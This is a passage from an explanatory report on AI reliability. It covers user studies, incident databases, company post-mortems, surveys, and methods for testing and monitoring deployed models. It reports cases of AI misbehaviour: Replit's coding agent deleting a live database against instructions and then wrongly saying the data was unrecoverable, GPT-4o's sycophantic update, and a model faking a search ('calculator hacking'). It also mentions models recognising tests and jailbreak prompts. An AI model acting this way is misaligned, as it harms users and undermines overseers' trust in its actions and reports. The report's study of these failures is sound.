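Unlike the experiments above, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) included people typing the questions. Each of the 1,298 participants in Britain read a medical scenario written by doctors, then had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

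When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right care in fewer than 44.2%.

Both the participants and the models made errors in the conversations. Participants often left out symptoms that the models needed, as a real patient might. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but they also mentioned others, and participants often failed to pick out the right one. Testing the models on the full written scenario would miss both problems.

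Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, and people who are ill may take more care than volunteers following a script. Still, the gap between a model's own score on medical questions and its users' scores is so large that the first is a poor predictor of the second.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients got better results than the real people and didn't predict where real people would struggle. This is a reason for caution about the Princeton team's airline results, in which a language model also played the customer.

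In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied whether people can predict where a model will fail. They showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would do on another. They collected almost 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks.

People tended to generalise about language models as they would about another person. Someone who answers a hard physics question can probably do simple arithmetic, but a language model that answers one sometimes can't. The researchers worked out how well each model would do on the questions that people would trust it with. When mistakes were costly, the more capable models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones. People had seen the more capable models succeed, so they trusted them with questions the models would get wrong. They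 had seen the smaller models fail and used them less.

### Does capability bring reliability?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues, is the best-known evidence against the common expectation that reliability will automatically increase as models improve. The researchers tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and asked people how hard each question was.

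Later models improved mostly on hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a model was safe to trust. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, for example by changing the subject. Later ones were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

The newest models in that study are from 2023, and some of its conclusions are outdated. The best models now make few mistakes on easy questions, even those chosen to expose errors.

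In reply to the objection, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. Until one is, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. They are right, but their reply doesn't establish how much reliability improves as accuracy rises.

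The main finding, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, depends partly on how the study scores reliability. The 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The weakest agent already scores high on reliability because it gets credit for failing consistently and has little accuracy to lose when someone rewords a task. Relative to the room left for improvement, reliability still lags accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The best agent's accuracy closes 76% of the weakest agent's gap to a perfect score, and the best reliability score closes 58%.

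*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well agents analyse changes in land from satellite pictures, provides the clearest evidence that capability does help. The researchers gave 12 models the same 226 questions three times. The last column shows consistency scores for four of the models, calculated with the Princeton team's formula.

| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right | Consistency |
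|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 44 | 53 | 129 | 0.79 |

The six leading models had mixed results on only 11 to 28 questions each, while GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100. Qwen 3.7 Flash was more consistent than Claude Haiku 5.5 only because it got more than half the questions wrong every time. A model's consistency can therefore fall as it improves from very poor to mediocre and then rise as it becomes good, which may explain why the Princeton team found little connection between consistency and accuracy.

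Even the leading models had mixed results on 13.7% of questions that involved mapping, compared with 4.6% of those they could answer by calculating from recorded data. Models are also inconsistent on harder work. On a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of questions right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

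The objection is partly right. As models improve, there are more tasks they solve on every attempt. They also break fewer rules, and their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, though partly because their accuracy has risen toward it. The number of tasks with unpredictable results falls more slowly, and may not fall at all for someone who keeps giving the model harder work.

Greater capability has helped agents least in identifying which of their answers are wrong. The most accurate of the 15 agents on the Princeton dashboard succeeded 80.0% of the time, but its discrimination score was 0.54, which means its stated confidence would give users almost no help in finding its wrong answers.

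## Incident records, company post-mortems and surveys

The agents in the Princeton experiment worked on tasks that researchers had chosen. Evidence about failures in ordinary use comes mostly from news reports, the companies that run the systems, and surveys.

### How the AI Incident Database collects reports

The AI Incident Database, which lists PULSE's picture of Obama as an incident, began in November 2020. To find early entries, its makers ran Google searches and read the promising results on the first three pages, according to the database's own history. Today members of the public and experts submit reports, and editors decide what to do with them.

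In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an event, and a report is a source document that describes it, such as a news article or a court filing. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) states that the database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, supported by more than 3,000 reports.

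*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to involve a specific event, an AI system, and harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the system. At least one source must support the essentials. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't qualify. Nor does an invented legal citation that stays in a private draft, though it does qualify once a lawyer files it in court.

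Because of its rule for near harm, the database leaves out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. It counts a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power as a near harm, but usually not a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down. Nobody can therefore use the database to calculate how often safeguards work.

Grouping is harder when one system fails many people. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one incident or one for every family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. Even if a popular chatbot rarely gives false answers, those answers can affect thousands of people in much the same way. The editors classify such repeats as variants but have no realistic way to find them all.

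### CSET's sample of 200 incidents

By October 2025 the database had more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since January. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, identifies six mechanisms by which the incidents came about. Only the first three in the table are intentional.

| Mechanism | Example from the database |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
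| Misuse | Forum users cloning celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | Faulty face recognition that led to wrongful arrests |
| Failure of human oversight | Drivers who stop paying attention while the car steers |
| Integration harm | A Starbucks scheduling program that cut costs but gave staff unpredictable hours |

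To check the scheme, Hoffmann classified 200 incidents drawn at random from the database. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. The share of incidents in the whole database that involve AI failure is probably between 38% and 51%. In another 48 cases Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, since outsiders rarely know which model was involved.

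In one of the older cases, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and the errors affected more than 19% of the people in the program. Recipients complained, but neither the state agency nor the software company found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm.

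In the other case, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take an English test. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas. The overall rate was enough to reveal a problem, because it was implausible that nearly everyone had cheated. But the reviewers worked through the tests one at a time, and apparently nobody looked at the overall rate.

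Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm depends only weakly on how capable a model is, because so many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. The examples show that simple systems can do serious harm, but not how their risk compares with that of more capable systems, since simple systems have been in use for longer and nobody knows how often people used each kind.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

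The number of incidents on record is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that get recorded.

Only the left-hand side is known. Here is an invented comparison of two chatbots:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Harmful failures | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Total failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 1% |
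| Recorded incidents | 20 | 5 |

Chatbot B fails ten times as often per use as Chatbot A but has a quarter as many recorded incidents, so a reader who saw only the last row would wrongly choose B.

Aviation deaths can be compared with the number of miles that passengers flew. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for those miles. Without the adjustment, the growth in air travel would have hidden much of the improvement. Companies that run AI systems can count requests, but they rarely publish the counts in a form that can be matched to incidents. They also don't know how many answers did harm.

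The share of failures recorded also varies, because it depends heavily on press coverage. Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many incidents that grab attention or fit current debates. Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and events reported in English, and to miss harm inside private organisations. MIT, which runs a tracker based on the same records, accepts that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

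The count for a single company can change without any new incident, because editors merge duplicate names and correct old labels. Products also keep their names while the technology behind them changes. The growth from 750 incidents to 1,200 in about a year is no evidence that AI systems became less reliable, because many more people were using them and more journalists were writing about them.

The records are much better evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen. One well-documented case is enough to prove this, and it often shows which safeguard was missing.

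### Four failures in ordinary use

**Air Canada.** After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot correctly told him that the airline offered such fares, and linked to the page that explained them. But it also told him that he could buy a ticket straight away and claim the reduction within 90 days, which the linked page ruled out. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt could have checked the answer by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another.

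**New York City.** In October 2023 the city launched a chatbot that answered business owners' questions using the city's official web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation, reported that the chatbot had told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both practices are illegal in New York. The city replied that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, and kept it online. Neither The Markup nor the city gave an error rate, so both accounts may well be true.

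**Replit.** In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. It quickly produced a working prototype, and he praised it publicly. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Nothing in the software enforced his instruction, which was only text in a conversation. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

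**Sullivan & Cromwell**, a large American law firm, filed an emergency bankruptcy motion in April 2026 that contained AI-generated legal errors. Atherton and McGregor use the case to show editors how to word an entry. They leave "allegedly" out of its title because they require the word only when the facts are still in dispute. The motion evidently read well enough to get past whatever checks the firm's lawyers made. The database would have no entry if a lawyer had caught the errors before filing, so it can't show how many legal drafts contain such errors or how often lawyers catch them.

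### OpenAI's overly flattering update

News reports seldom explain why a company's own tests missed a failure. Post-mortems, the accounts that organisations publish of their own failures, sometimes do.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in 2025.

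The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores the model's replies, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

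Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% (after either of two changes) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% (after both changes) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours the flattering reply over the honest one only when both changes are made, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

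Before releasing the combined update, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide.

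None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, but that work hadn't yet become part of the release process. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concern was more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable data over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

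The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also used to train the model. That training had taught the model to win approval, so the fault probably raised its test score.

OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the full release before the problem became clear. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

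The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to explain the known limitations of future updates.

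OpenAI doesn't report how often its expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so this case alone doesn't show that their opinions should get more weight. If they felt uneasy every time, their warning in April carried little information, and letting such warnings block a launch would stop nearly every update.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025 because of problems in the software that ran the models, not in their training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped in time.

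| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | 4–12 September |

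The earlier example, in which a model gives Canberra a probability of 50% and Sydney 40%, illustrates the last fault. If the software drops the most probable token, the user gets Sydney even though the model ranked the right answer first. A test of the model's probabilities would not have detected this fault.

In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But it had also been hiding a deeper bug in the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. That bug appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

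Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the loss of quality users were reporting. The company writes that this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question can still be right.

A benchmark could easily miss the misrouting, which at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. For a rough estimate, suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right and every misrouted request fails. The score would drop by 0.64 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. Detecting the drop reliably would take around 30,000 questions, and more in practice, since many misrouted requests would still have received a correct answer.

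On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A problem affecting that many requests should show up clearly on a benchmark, but only if the test questions are routed like users' requests. Anthropic's list of improvements includes running quality tests continuously on the live systems to catch this kind of error, which suggests that its earlier tests didn't run that way.

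A small percentage of requests also affected a much larger percentage of users. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one such error in about 45 requests. But the chances weren't independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual.

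Users had begun complaining in early August, but staff couldn't easily tell their reports from the usual complaints. The company opened an investigation only late in the month. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. The symptoms differed between models and hardware, so the reports contradicted one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bad answers harder to find and reproduce.

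Besides the tests on live systems, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It replaced the fast, approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

Neither company's new tests would have revealed the other's fault, because a test for flattery doesn't detect misrouted requests and ordinary benchmarks run on live servers don't detect flattery. In both cases people noticed a problem before the measurements showed one. This doesn't prove that people are generally better at detecting faults, because a fault that an automatic test catches before release rarely leads to a public post-mortem. The companies also wrote these accounts themselves, and outsiders can't check most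 of the details.

### What banks, developers and users report

Surveys can uncover failures that never become news. But respondents can report only what they noticed and are willing to admit, and the wording of the question affects what their answers mean.

The Bank of England surveyed banks in August 2020, a few months after Instacart's forecasts had gone wrong. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks, which together held about 88% of the assets of all UK banks. The Bank asked them what problems or opportunities the pandemic had created for their existing machine-learning and data-science applications. Around 35% of the banks, which would be nine of the 26, reported a negative effect on model performance, one of the topics listed.

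Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and lenders' agreements to postpone mortgage payments, which required banks to recalibrate their models. They point out that the answers only separate small effects from large ones and don't show how much the affected models mattered to a bank.

Some of the other 65% may also have been harmed. Banks learn much later than Instacart whether a forecast was right, because a borrower may take months or years to default. In August 2020 many borrowers had permission to delay payments, so some banks could not yet have known whether their credit models still worked. The banks also received the survey from their supervisors at the regulator, which may have made some reluctant to report problems. The Bank of England's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021),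 called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation.

None of the banks said machine learning had become less important to them because of the pandemic, and half said it had become more important. This suggests that a model can still be worth using after its performance declines.

The most detailed survey of AI agents is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). They received 306 valid responses from people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 development teams. When asked about development priorities, 38% put core technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The researchers conclude that reliability is the main obstacle, although core technical performance also covers robustness and the ability to handle more users.

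The interviews suggest that developers can use these agents despite their unreliability because they limit what the agents can do. In 68% of the deployed systems, an agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Just over half of the systems mainly serve a company's own employees, who can spot mistakes more easily and suffer less from them. Some teams also keep old models running because a newer model would break the prompts and tests they had built around the old one.

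The most quoted result is that 74% of the deployed agents rely on people to check their output. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one, so the 74% represents 23 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. This sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited mostly through events and online networks connected with their field. They present their results as evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

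The results are also subject to survivorship bias, because a company that abandoned an agent as too unreliable would not be among the 86. The survey is therefore useful for learning how developers make unreliable agents usable, but it does not reliably show how often they fail to.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed benchmark for their agent. They relied on user feedback, A/B tests and monitoring, partly because their tasks were too specialised for existing benchmarks. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. An AI agent's mistake in insurance, for example, may be discovered only after it causes a financial loss or delays approval of a patient's treatment. These teams would struggle to give an error rate even if survey researchers asked for one.

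The largest survey, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers users and was published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and asked them, among other things, whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one person could raise several concerns. Unreliability was the most common, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Sycophancy came up in 10.8% of the answers.

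These percentages measure worry rather than experience, because the question was about the future of AI. A separate analysis of the whole interviews, which comes closer to measuring experience, found that 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions and 29% had seen this for themselves, while 22% described AI as a help in making decisions. This was the only one of five pairs of harms and benefits in which more people mentioned the harm.

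The 29% depends on how much people use AI, so it isn't an error rate either. If one answer in 1,000 contained an error that a user noticed, someone who asked 1,000 questions a year would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one, while someone who asked ten would have a 1% chance.

The sample is also biased in opposing directions. All the participants had Claude accounts, and Anthropic notes that active users have already found AI valuable, so people who gave up on it because of its mistakes are probably missing. The interview also asked about hopes before concerns. But people with a bad experience to describe may have been more willing to take part.

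Surveys miss errors that respondents don't notice, however large the sample. The programmers who confidently accepted code with hidden defects would have reported no failure. Nearly half of the lawyers in Anthropic's study had experienced unreliability firsthand, well above the average. AI may make more mistakes in legal work, but lawyers also have more reason than most people to check citations, so they are more likely to discover fake ones.

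## Methods for catching failures before and after release

After their failures, OpenAI and Anthropic each added checks for the faults they had just found. Catching unknown faults requires broader methods, which developers can apply before release, during a limited release, or after full release.

### Tests split by group and condition

A small group has little effect on the overall score, so testers need to score each group separately and include enough cases from each. In a random sample of 1,000 parcels, about 20 have handwritten labels, and the measured accuracy on those 20 is typically off by 11 percentage points. If the tester instead takes 500 parcels with handwritten labels and 500 without, the typical error for handwritten labels falls to about 2 points. The tester can still calculate overall accuracy by weighting the two scores by how common each kind of label is in use.

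Of the three main cases, PULSE would have benefited most from separate scores for each kind of input, although its developers would also have needed a more varied set of faces and a score that detects a change of race. GPT-3 is harder to test this way because nobody could list the kinds of question its users would ask. Instacart could not have foreseen its failure from separate scores for each product in February 2020, because eggs and toilet paper were still reliably in stock.

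Even careful testers may have too few cases to judge how well a model works for some groups. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, evaluated a model that uses ultrasound pictures of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have a blockage that needs surgery. The model caught more than 90% of blocked kidneys in every group that had any, which the researchers took as support for its safety. It caught 100% of them in girls, but only six of the scans showed a girl's blocked kidney. A model that catches just 61% of girls' blocked kidneys would get all six right about one time in twenty. The model also scored 100% for infants with swelling in both kidneys, but that group had only one blocked kidney. The paper gives the margin of error for both groups as 100% to 100%, which is far too narrow.

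Splitting the results by group also produces false leads. If a tester compares 20 groups with the average at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look significantly different by chance. A surprising result for one group therefore needs a second test on new cases.

### Deliberate variation of inputs

A tester can catch some failures without an answer key by changing a case in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. If a model gives incompatible answers to two wordings of the same medical question, at least one answer is wrong.

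Mechanical engineers overload a part to make it fail sooner. In their survey of reliability engineering for AI, Pan and colleagues describe similar ways to speed up failures in AI systems, by running many more tasks, feeding in corrupted or hostile data, and disturbing the surroundings with bad weather or broken tools. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, and five factors with four settings each already give 1,024. A well-chosen set of 16 includes every pair of settings, though it can miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once.

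Testing a system on altered inputs suits GPT-3 best, because a few dozen rewordings of each question would have exposed its sensitivity to phrasing before any patient used it. Instacart could also have used a version of this method. In *This is not a drill*, Kahn (2020) reports that Jay Schuren, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, advises simulating a week in which thousands of people want six months' worth of toilet paper. Such a simulation would have shown how many days Instacart's forecasts took to catch up with demand, though it would not have predicted the pandemic.

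A test made up of deliberately difficult inputs doesn't measure how often a system will fail in use. It can also miss failures, because testers vary only what they think to vary. Marcus and Davis, for example, discovered by accident that a blank space at the end of a prompt could change GPT-3's answer.

### Replay of past real use

A developer with records of real use doesn't have to guess what people will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model:

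1. They pick conversations at random from recent use, with identifying details removed.
2. They keep each one up to a user's message and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool.
5. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, which OpenAI can compare with the real rate after release.

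The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those categories, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test was right 54% of the time.

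Replay was much worse at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched. This is encouraging, but a company can't know before release how closely its replay software matches the live service.

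Replay also eases the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked a model to judge whether conversations came from a test, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Replaying past use is likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method also doesn't work for a new product, which has no past use to replay, so it was not an option for GPT-3 and PULSE in 2020. A public collection of chats can partly substitute for past use. Using one from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

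Instacart had plenty of records, but replaying February's orders would have given no warning of the change in March. Replay becomes useful after such a change, when engineers can train one model on ten days of data and another on 28, have both forecast the following day, and see which was closer.

### Silent running

In a silent trial, a model's predictions on live cases are recorded but hidden from the people making decisions. Kwong and colleagues ran their kidney model this way at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in an earlier test on past scans to 0.50, no better than guessing, and it labelled every kidney as blocked.

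The researchers first suspected that the model failed because the new patients were younger than those in the training data and their blocked kidneys were more often on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training pictures were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new pictures to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached an AUC of about 0.91 in a second silent trial, but it still wrongly flagged almost half of the healthy kidneys.

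Splitting the original test by age or sex could not have revealed this fault, because every picture in that test had the same format. The drop is unusually large compared with those in *DEPLOYR*, which reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One possible reason is that some information in the hospital's archive wasn't yet available when the models made their predictions.

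The mix of patients can also change. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run on 375 chest X-ray examinations in May and June 2020. Patients got worse within four days in 10.1% of cases, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who will get worse and 20% of those who won't. About half of its alarms would be right in the test set, but only 31% in the silent run, even though those two rates are the same in both.

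Another advantage of silent running is that the predictions don't affect the outcomes they are compared with. Once doctors act on a warning, a patient they treat in time looks like a false alarm. But because doctors don't act on the predictions in a silent trial, it can't show that the system benefits anyone, as the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out. That benefit may not appear when people use the system, as in the experiment where British volunteers did no better with a chatbot than without one.

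*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the patients' actual conditions.

Nabla could have run GPT-3 alongside its staff without using its answers, and had doctors compare them with the staff's. Instacart could run a new forecast alongside the old one. PULSE could not be tested this way because there was no existing process to run it alongside.

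### Exposing a small share of users

The next step is to let a few people use the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. The main benefit is that this limits harm. If a service handles a million requests a day and a new version fails dangerously once in 10,000 requests, releasing it to everyone causes about 100 dangerous failures a day, while releasing it to 1% of users causes about one.

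Rare faults are hard to detect in a small release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 1% to 1.5% of users, a company needs about 7,700 people on each version. Detecting a doubling of serious harm, from one user in 100,000 to two, requires about 2.4 million people on each version. Small releases therefore work for detecting common faults and faults so striking that one report is enough to reveal them.

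GPT-3 and PULSE both failed in striking ways. OpenAI first gave GPT-3 to selected outsiders, and Nabla's staff were among those who found dangerous answers then. A few dozen testers with varied faces would probably have found PULSE's bias within a day. Instacart's failure didn't start with a new version, so a staged release could only have helped the company test its repairs.

Small-scale releases did not catch OpenAI's flattering update or Anthropic's server faults. OpenAI measured user approval, which was the wrong measure because users liked the flattery. Before a company sees any data from a staged release, it should write down which results will stop the release.

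Medicine has the most elaborate sequence of tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, proposes tests on past patients' data, tests at other hospitals and in later periods, a silent run, a small study with doctors, a randomised trial, and monitoring after release. Few developers of writing assistants would accept a process that slow, and they don't need to, because a bad paragraph does little harm.

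### Monitoring outcomes

When outcomes are known quickly, the best monitor is a running count of errors. With 100 reports from shoppers, chance typically moves a 93% found rate by 2.6 points, so a fall to 61% would be clear almost immediately. A fall from 93% to 92% would take about 6,000 reports to detect clearly. The same calculation applies within each store or category, where reports are scarcer.

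Correct answers to check a live system against are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected this and other difficulties that practitioners described at three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in 87 papers. User feedback is a poor replacement for correct answers. One workshop participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

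A company can instead pay experts to check a random sample. If a chatbot normally gets 5% of medical questions wrong, checking 300 answers a week would reveal a rise to 10% within about a week. It would probably miss replies that encourage suicide if they occur once in 100,000 conversations. This method is mostly unavailable for PULSE, because a checker needs a sharp photograph of the same person.

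### Monitoring inputs: a drift test and its false alarms

When outcomes are slow, an operator can at least check whether the inputs still look like those in the tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to do this for one measurement, such as the amount each customer spends on an order. The operator takes n orders from a normal period and m from today. For every amount, the test compares the share of orders below that amount in the two samples. The largest gap between the shares is D, and the operator raises the alarm if

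D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

With 1,000 orders in each sample, the limit is 6.1 percentage points. If 50% of orders normally total less than $60 but only 42% do today, the gap is at least 8 points, and the alarm goes off.

The factor 1.36 gives a false alarm on 5% of the days when nothing has changed. An operator who tests 20 measurements every day will therefore get about 365 false alarms a year, and staff will soon stop reading them. Raising the factor to 1.95 cuts the number to about seven a year, but it also raises the limit to 8.7 points, so the change in the example could go unnoticed.

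Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because the test then detects real changes that are too small to affect anyone. With 100,000 orders in each sample, the limit drops to 0.6 points.

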